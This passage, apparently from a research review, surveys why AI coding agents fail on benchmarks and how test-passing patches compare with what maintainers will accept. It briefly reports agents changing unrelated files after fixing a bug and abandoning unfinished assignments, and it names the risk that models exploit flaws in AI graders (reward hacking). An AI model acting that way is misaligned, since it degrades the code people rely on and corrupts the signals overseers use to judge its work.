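The results were quite different on PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in four programming languages. In 60% of its failures, GPT-5 had not looked at the relevant code, and in 31% it wrote a wrong patch in the right place. Kim, Wang and colleagues suggest that files are harder to find in projects that use several languages. Familiarity may also matter, since models can often name the right file in a SWE-bench project without seeing its code. Agents may therefore have more trouble finding the relevant code in projects they have never seen than in SWE-bench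 projects.

An agent can also write a wrong patch in the right place because the hidden tests check for a detail the task didn't state, rather than because it reasoned badly. About 111 of GPT-5's failures on SWE-bench Verified were wrong patches in the right place. The 82 or so tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty could account for up to three-quarters of these failures, but the true share is probably much lower because models do pass some of those tasks.

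The researchers also found a failure that fits none of the four causes. In 40% of the 914 wrong-patch failures they examined, the agent made progress on the right code and then abandoned or overwrote it. In five runs, the agent wrote a patch identical to the human fix and later destroyed it. All five patches passed when the researchers submitted them. These agents had enough information to find the answer but didn't recognise it when they had. More thinking could make this worse if it leads an agent to keep revising.

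### Requests that leave out what the user wants

Developers rarely write requests as complete as a SWE-bench issue. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that developers typed to coding agents with 1,229 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Of the real requests, 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with an extra such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark issues contained so little. About 5% of the real bug reports described the behaviour the user wanted, compared with 74% of those in the benchmarks.

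To measure the effect, the researchers chose 381 benchmark tasks with unusually complete descriptions. They had GPT-5.4 sort the sentences by the kind of information they contained, removed some kinds, and rewrote the rest in the casual style of real users. One resulting request, for Django, reads in full: "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." They left the code and hidden tests unchanged.

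All seven models in the experiment did worse on the realistic requests, even with reasoning switched on. The average resolution rate fell by 6.4 points, from about 47% to 40%. The drop was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features. Six of the models took slightly more steps on the shorter requests, but the extra exploration didn't make up for the missing details.

The average loss was about 0.26 in log-odds, compared with a gain of about 0.4 from raising the thinking setting from lowest to highest on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but leaving out what users normally leave out seems to undo a good part of the gain from extra thinking.

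The researchers then removed one kind of information at a time, using four of the models. For bug fixes, removing miscellaneous extras, details of the user's system and steps for reproducing the bug lowered the resolution rate by only 1.8 points in total. Also removing the description of the desired behaviour lowered it by another 8.0 points. For new features, removing the user's motivation lowered the rate by an average of 3.4 points, though the drop was statistically clear for only one model. Casual wording had no consistent effect.

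This pattern makes sense if agents can find some kinds of missing information themselves. An agent can often reproduce a bug by running the program, and it can look up which software versions are installed. But if a program crashes on an empty list, running it won't reveal whether the user would prefer an empty result or a clear error message. Either would stop the crash, but the hidden tests may accept only one.

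For the same reason, the 6.4-point drop partly measures how often a model's reasonable guess differed from the original developer's choice. The agents also could not ask questions, and the experiment did not include the strongest models of the time. But models that remembered the official fixes could have filled in missing details from memory, which would have made the drop smaller.

### Requirements held by 26 colleagues

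Xuan (2026), in *SWE-CoWork*, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, describe a benchmark in which an agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues whom it can ask for information. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real codebase. The agent starts with a briefing of about 200 words. It has eight hours to search the company's chats, documents and project board and to collect the remaining requirements, which about six colleagues hold on average. The assignments are much larger than SWE-bench's, with reference solutions that add nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files on average.

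GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests for new behaviour but completed only eight of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed only seven. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages and obtained roughly 2% of the requirements they held.

In a second experiment, Astra got every requirement at the start, and its share of passed tests rose by about 16 points, to 79%. Missing information therefore explains about 16 of the 37 points it had lost, or 43%. The other 57% remained even when Astra had all the requirements. The split was almost the same in a separate analysis of Opus 5.5. Cornelißen reports that the agent already knew the requirement in 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to one.

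Giving Astra complete requirements didn't increase the number of assignments it finished. The error rate on individual requirements may be enough to explain why agents complete so few assignments. Opus reported 826 requirements as done, or about eight per assignment, and 31% of them failed their tests. If each requirement had an independent 69% chance of being right, all eight would be right about 5% of the time, which is close to the 7% of assignments that Opus completed.

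Opus sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Colleagues asked it to wait in 450 cases, and it never followed up in 153 of them. In 49 runs, it stopped work with part of the assignment unfinished. The agent could have got the information or finished the job in these cases, but it lost track of what was outstanding. Keeping a list of outstanding items might help more than reasoning more about each step.

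These results may not carry over fully to real offices, because GPT-5.6 Terra simulated all the colleagues. The detailed analysis covers only Opus, and another model, Astra, classified Opus's behaviour.

### Ten tasks on private company code

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark, unrelated to RealSWE, that uses private code licensed from companies, so models can't have memorised the fixes. Each company also has its own conventions, which the agent must discover. In one task, an invoicing service has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some use an outside tax service that calculates the rate from the customer's address, and some collect no tax. The agent must handle all three, exempt certain customers, and report each paid sale to the tax service.

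Each model attempted every task eight times, using its own company's coding agent where there was one. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best resolution rate, 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 33.8%. With only ten tasks, neither the ranking nor the scores are very reliable. Fable's 31 successes in 80 runs have a standard error of about 5 percentage points if all the tasks were equally hard for it, and about 15 if it always solved some and never solved the rest. By comparison, SWE-Bench Pro's private set has 276 tasks from 18 codebases, according to Scale Labs. Specific Labs also benefits commercially from evidence that private code is a harder test.

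Specific Labs states that its tests require only behaviour that an agent could read in the instructions or reasonably discover. If so, the low scores shouldn't be due to requirements that agents had no way to learn. But without a version of the tasks that supplies the company's conventions in advance, the scores don't show whether agents searched poorly or thought poorly. The same uncertainty applies to the Rails tickets on which Fable failed the same checks at both effort levels.

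### Reasoning about what the code will do

The best evidence for a lack of thought comes from Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*. They searched 7,955 trajectories from six scaffolds for code reasoning, in which the agent, before acting, works out what a piece of code will do when it runs. Following a variable through a loop counts, but deciding which file to open doesn't. Claude Fable 5 labelled the steps and wrote search patterns to find similar ones. Three people checked 120 trajectories, and their majority verdict matched the automatic one on 112.

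About two-thirds of the trajectories contained code reasoning. Agents resolved the task in 69.84% of those trajectories, compared with 50.81% of the others. Easy tasks don't explain the difference, because agents reasoned about code more often on hard ones. But better models may write out more of their reasoning, and OpenAI keeps its models' full reasoning private, so some trajectories without visible code reasoning may have contained plenty of it. The evidence for this link was very strong in mini-SWE-agent (p ≈ 10⁻⁴¹) but much weaker in the three other scaffolds that the researchers could test separately (p between 0.02 and 0.05).

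To find out whether code reasoning causes better results, Liu and colleagues built a scaffold called DeskCheck, after the practice of tracing a program by hand. It first explores the project without changing anything, then picks chains of function calls that might lead to the bug, creates an input for each, and has the model trace what the code would do with it. The model then writes a patch and traces that too. Next, a sub-agent with a clean context lists the requirements in the issue and traces the patch against each one. Finally, the model works out the correct outputs for a range of unusual inputs, turns them into tests and runs them. A mismatch at any of the later stages sends the patch back for repair.

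The researchers ran DeskCheck on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, with the project history removed and the network closed.

| Model | Comparison scaffold | Resolved without DeskCheck | Resolved with DeskCheck | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | mini-SWE-agent | 54.72% | 65.25% | 5.27 → 5.61 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | mini-SWE-agent | 53.08% | 59.37% | 1.65 → 1.42 million |
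| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 42.82% | 51.16% | 5.89 → 6.75 million |

Across the three models, DeskCheck solved 220 tasks that the comparison scaffold failed, and failed about 36 that the comparison scaffold solved. Liu and colleagues then gave the comparison scaffolds two more tries at the 220 tasks. The scaffolds solved 37 of them, so luck explains only a small part of the gain.

All three models were already running at high reasoning effort, and Luna used 14% fewer tokens with DeskCheck than without it. The improvement therefore came mainly from directing the model's thinking at particular questions rather than from more thinking. This may help explain why raising the effort setting had such uneven results. A higher setting lets an agent think more, but doesn't make it work out what its patch would do with a particular input.

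DeskCheck also divides the work among sub-agents, which might have helped by itself. On a sample of 100 tasks with MiniMax-M3, the researchers kept this structure but removed the code reasoning, and the system resolved 53%, the same as mini-SWE-agent. Restoring the reasoning stage by stage raised the rate to 56%, 58%, 61% and then 68%. With only 100 tasks, most of these steps are too small to trust individually, but the total gain of 15 points is less likely to be due to chance. The largest gain came when the agent reasoned about inputs and outputs before writing tests, and it could then check that reasoning by running code.

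Better thinking also could not prevent every failure. DeskCheck and mini-SWE-agent both failed 234 tasks with MiniMax-M3. Three people compared the patches with the issue descriptions and judged 94 of DeskCheck's (40%) to be correct. As in the pylint task that OpenAI audited, some hidden tests called functions by names that the issue never gave.

### Eight requirements in a Proton Mail task

One SWE-Bench Pro task comes from the e-mail service Proton Mail and concerns the date a subscription ends. A customer who has paid for the current term may also have a second one scheduled, so there are two possible end dates. If the customer is cancelling or has turned off automatic renewal, the program should use only the end of the current term. The issue's long description includes this rule among several others.

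mini-SWE-agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, produced a patch that changed 15 of the 23 places changed by the human fix, and the patch failed. DeskCheck, using the same model, also began with an incomplete patch. Its audit stage then turned the issue into eight requirements. The patch met six and left one necessary file untouched.

To check the rule about the two terms, the model invented a customer whose current term ends at time 1,000 and whose next term ends at time 9,999. It traced the patched code and found that it always returned 1,000. That is right for a customer who is cancelling, but the code had no setting for cancellation and ignored the next term for everyone, so the model recorded a violation.

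Another requirement was that, when the program uses only the current term, it should return a result showing that the subscription expires soon and that renewal is off, along with the date and the plan's name. The model traced a second invented subscription through the patch and found that the code returned only a formatted date for display on a web page, so other parts of the program could not have got the plan's name or the renewal status from it. The model recorded another violation, and the repair stage used both violations to finish the patch. The finished patch passed the hidden test for the new behaviour, which the earlier patch had failed.

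The agent had overlooked a stated requirement, even though everything it needed was in the issue or the code. Thinking more about the first six requirements wouldn't have fixed this. But tracing code without running it is also unreliable. Across the three models, the audit stage flagged 804 patches, and the repair stage dismissed the objections to 262 of them as false alarms. Only 126 of those 262 tasks were resolved, so some of the dismissed objections may have been right.

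### More files and larger codebases

Larger changes give an agent more code to find and more requirements to keep track of. In the RealSWE tasks, the human-written solution changes an average of 82 lines in three files for a bug fix and 187 lines in five files for a new feature. With the original, complete descriptions, the seven models resolved an average of 53% of the bug fixes and 41% of the new features. Features differ from bugs in other ways too, so size may not explain the whole gap.

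Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, tested this on a much larger scale, with 45,769 tasks that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had attempted about five times each. They trained a program to predict which tasks the model would solve at least once. Given one solved task and one unsolved task, the program picked the solved one 86% of the time. It was right 85% of the time using only measurements of the human fix, such as how many lines it deleted and how many separate places it changed, and 84% of the time using only the size and layout of the repository. With only measurements of the issue's wording, it was right just 60% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time.

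Al-Haque and Johnson measured features such as sentence structure and ambiguous pronouns, not whether the issue described the desired behaviour. Their result agrees with RealSWE's finding that style matters little. We can't infer much from it about missing requirements, so it doesn't contradict the finding that missing details matter.

The effect of repository size is also less certain than the 84% makes it appear. The training and test data contained different tasks from the same repositories, with about 29 tasks per repository on average. The program could therefore have learned to recognise particular repositories by their size and layout and associate them with how hard their tasks were. The study also covers only one model in one scaffold, and that combination may be unusually bad at navigating large projects.

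A long task also leaves less room in the context window, which has to hold both the agent's reasoning and the code. If a crowded context were the main problem, giving each stage of the work a clean context should help. In the DeskCheck experiment, clean contexts made no difference without the added code reasoning, although a modest benefit might not show up in a sample of 100 tasks. Kim, Wang and colleagues also found that one of the ways agents spoil their own progress doesn't depend on trajectory length.

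When a fix covers several places, agents often find the right files but miss some of the functions inside them. On 107 Python bugs, Liu and colleagues found that mini-SWE-agent's final patches with GPT-5.6 Luna covered an average of 90% of the files in the human fix but only 46% of the functions. Patches from DeskCheck, which adds reasoning, covered 89% of the files and 64% of the functions. The added reasoning helped the model identify what else had to change in code it could already find, but didn't help it find more files.

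In one of the cases behind these averages, Claude Haiku 4.5 was fixing a crash in the qutebrowser web browser. The bug affected a group of eight functions, and the issue report mentioned a problem with looping over settings. Haiku found the group and wrote tests for the seven functions that contained such a loop. It missed the eighth, which crashed on the same bad settings without looping over them. DeskCheck found the fault by tracing an invalid setting through that function.

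DeskCheck beat mini-SWE-agent by 9.4 points on tasks where the human fix changed one file, by 8.7 where it changed two or three, and by 8.0 where it changed four or more. Forced reasoning therefore helped nearly as much on large changes as on small ones, at least within SWE-Bench Pro. The assignments in SWE-CoWork are far larger, and nobody has published a similar test on changes of that size.

Taking more steps doesn't reliably make up for weak reasoning or poor searching. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks in large projects, where the median request was 148 words long and the median solution changed 471 lines. With partial credit for incomplete solutions, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, and the weakest models between 32% and 34%. The models' median number of steps ranged from 33 to 166 and had little relation to their scores.

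## Whether code that passes tests is usable and speeds up developers

An agent could fix the Auckland bug without touching the faulty helper. It could write a new date conversion inside the spreadsheet export and leave the extra day for New Zealand in the reminders module. Every date would be right and every test would pass, so SWE-bench would count the task as resolved. But the project would handle time zones in three ways, and the next programmer to change how it handles them would have to find all three.

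Tests check what a program does when it runs. The maintainers who decide whether to merge a change into the project also care whether other people can read the code, whether it reuses what the project already has, and how hard it will be to change later. They expect documentation and new tests too.

### What reviewers made of patches that passed

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its patches and judged none ready to merge.

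Four of the 15 patches passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three broke formatting or type-checking rules, and one didn't correctly resolve its issue. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four, about a third of the time the original work had taken. Apart from incorrect behaviour, these faults were about as common in the patches that failed the tests, so passing the tests may be a poor guide to the other qualities. But four patches are far too few to establish that, and both projects have unusually high standards.

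Seven months later, METR (2026) published a larger comparison. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

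The comparison favoured the models in some ways. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault of all four passing patches in the earlier study, and the tasks were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. But the models were also at a disadvantage because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which could have biased them against the models. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults in the models' patches, and does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do.

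### Whether training on tests neglects quality

A model that gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests gets nothing extra for readable code or good documentation. Such a reward can even reinforce bad habits, as Together AI found when its agents fixed a bug and then changed unrelated files. If AI developers train models mostly on such rewards, test scores will probably rise faster than maintainers' approval of the code.

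In METR's data they did, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error is 5.5 points. When the comparison includes only models that held the record at their release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so this is very weak evidence of neglect.

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. The next step, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. OpenAI and Anthropic both use reinforcement learning to teach their models to reason, so that training evidently doesn't always lead to poor code. It may still push models toward poor code, with other training making up for it. To find out, researchers would have to compare a single model's code before and after training on verifiable rewards, which METR's studies did not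 do.

AI developers can also reward models for some of these qualities during training. A program can check formatting, and a language model can judge readability. METR points out that the gap between test scores and usable code could close if such judges work well enough. But models could learn to exploit flaws in the judges, a risk known as reward hacking, which led DeepSeek to avoid neural graders for reasoning tasks.

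### FrontierCode's blocking criteria

Cognition's FrontierCode tests whether a change is fit to merge. To build it, Lu and colleagues had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the developer lists grading criteria and marks each as blocking or non-blocking. Blocking criteria are requirements the maintainer would insist on before accepting the change, such as correct behaviour, adequate speed or a limit on how much code the patch touches. Non-blocking criteria cover qualities such as style and readability. A patch that misses any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

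Besides running hidden tests, the grader checks the agent's own tests by running them on the old, broken code, where they should fail. A language model reviews the patch for readability and fit with the project's conventions. Another tool adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent chose, which should prevent failures like the one in the pylint task.

One task asks the agent to write a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING`, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and sends it to the program's error output, and to use it for every warning in the project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but if the maintainers later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The task's author made this a blocking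 criterion, so the patch scored zero. Another maintainer might have merged it and tidied up later, and the 68% acceptance rate for human patches suggests that such judgements vary a good deal.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, sets a higher standard. Its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria than those in version 1.0, and its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Version 2.0 also puts more emphasis on thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the code. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

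| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The same models took both versions, each at its best effort setting, so their scores fell because the test was harder. The extra blocking criteria could explain the whole drop for the top two models. A simple estimate assumes that version 1.1 had about as many blocking criteria per task as version 1.0, that a model meets each one with the same independent probability, and that its score roughly equals its chance of meeting them all. With 43% more criteria, Opus 5.5's score would then fall from 54.6% to 0.546^1.43,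 or 42%, slightly below its actual 45.5%. The same calculation gives 41% for Astra, which scored 42.8%, but 31% for Kimi K3, which scored only 17.7%. The weaker models must have struggled with something else too, possibly the larger changes or the requirements they had to infer.

Cognition sells coding agents and trains SWE-2, so it has a commercial interest in how hard the benchmark looks and which models do well. It also keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to avoid contamination, which makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. The new scores show no obvious favouritism, though, since SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among these eight models.

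### Developers with and without AI

A patch that needs half an hour of cleaning up may still save time. Early trials found that AI tools made programmers faster. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, randomly gave some of 96 Google engineers access to AI features and estimated that these cut the time for one complex task by about 21%. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined trials at three companies that gave an autocomplete tool to a random subset of 4,867 developers. Those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points.

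Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found the opposite in METR's first trial. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%.

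The developers' recorded time covered revisions after a colleague's review, so it included the work of bringing AI code up to the project's standards. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues found evidence that AI helped less because the projects were very large and the developers already knew them well. They warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

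The 19% slowdown is out of date, but no reliable figure has replaced it. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

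METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that prohibited AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most, and the true speed-up is probably larger.

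Other methods give much higher figures but rely on guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. In a survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed and a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how wrong the first trial's participants had been. METR (2026) also had a language model estimate how long seven of its staff would have needed for tasks they had done with Claude Code, and got time savings of roughly 1.5 to 13 times. Such figures probably overstate the gain in overall productivity, because people choose which tasks to give an agent and may give it work they would never have done by hand.

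### Twice as many pull requests at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

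AI may not have caused all of the increase. The company didn't assign AI use at random, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. By this measure, AI users were producing 1.46 times as much by April 2026. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, so the researchers put AI's total effect between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. Even the lower figure is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither of which is statistically significant at the 5% level.

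The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. That fits METR's finding of a slowdown on large, mature projects.

He and colleagues checked for damage to quality by counting reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones. Reverts did not rise as a share of all pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. But developers don't usually revert a change just because it is awkward to build on, and when the total number of pull requests rises quickly, the number of bad ones can grow without raising the share of reverts.

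The share of pull requests with at least one human review also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI tools took over much of the reviewing. Merging is an even weaker sign of quality in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in these projects, 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

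### From commits to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether extra code becomes finished software, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI in the same period may have been using it privately.

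Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. But the number of projects a developer worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (versions published for use) by 30%. The number of lines of code was more than 17 times as high, which suggests that it is a poor measure of output.

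Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. People still have to review, combine and release what AI writes, and more code can't fully replace that effort. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. To see what that means, take a single stage of production in which code X and human effort H count equally and both start at 1. Output is then

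Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If AI doubles the code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. With unlimited code it rises by only 26%. Better code could loosen the limit by needing less review, so the faults that METR's maintainers found may be part of the bottleneck.

The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the researchers checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them. The study provides little evidence about software that companies build for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

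### A trial that would isolate reasoning

None of these studies separates the effect of reasoning training from that of better tools and better models in general, because they compare people with and without AI, or before and after they adopted it. The evidence on new models is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains tracked the timing of major model launches. He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after three releases of Anthropic's models, though few developers were still working without AI by then.

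To isolate the effect of reasoning, a company could train two copies of one base model on the same data, with the same practice in repositories. It would use reinforcement learning to teach one copy to write long chains of thought, and use the same amount of computation to train the other to act with short ones. Researchers would put each copy in a simple scaffold and an elaborate one, making four combinations. Developers would list their tasks in advance, and a computer would assign each task to one combination without telling the developer which. Because every task would come with an agent, few developers would probably refuse to take part or hold back their best tasks, as some did in METR's second trial.

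The main outcome would be the total time the developer and reviewers spend before a maintainer accepts the change. Some months later, the researchers would also time other developers as they extend the code. A controlled experiment cited by He and colleagues tested code this way and found no penalty for code written with AI, although other studies they cite found that AI adds complexity and technical debt, the future work that hasty code creates.

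Becker and colleagues' confidence interval implies a standard error of about 8% from 246 tasks. If tasks in a new trial varied as much, it would need about 1,100 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in time between the two copies. Paying developers $150 an hour for two hours per task would cost about $330,000. Getting the models would be harder, since only a company that trains its own could supply the matched pair.
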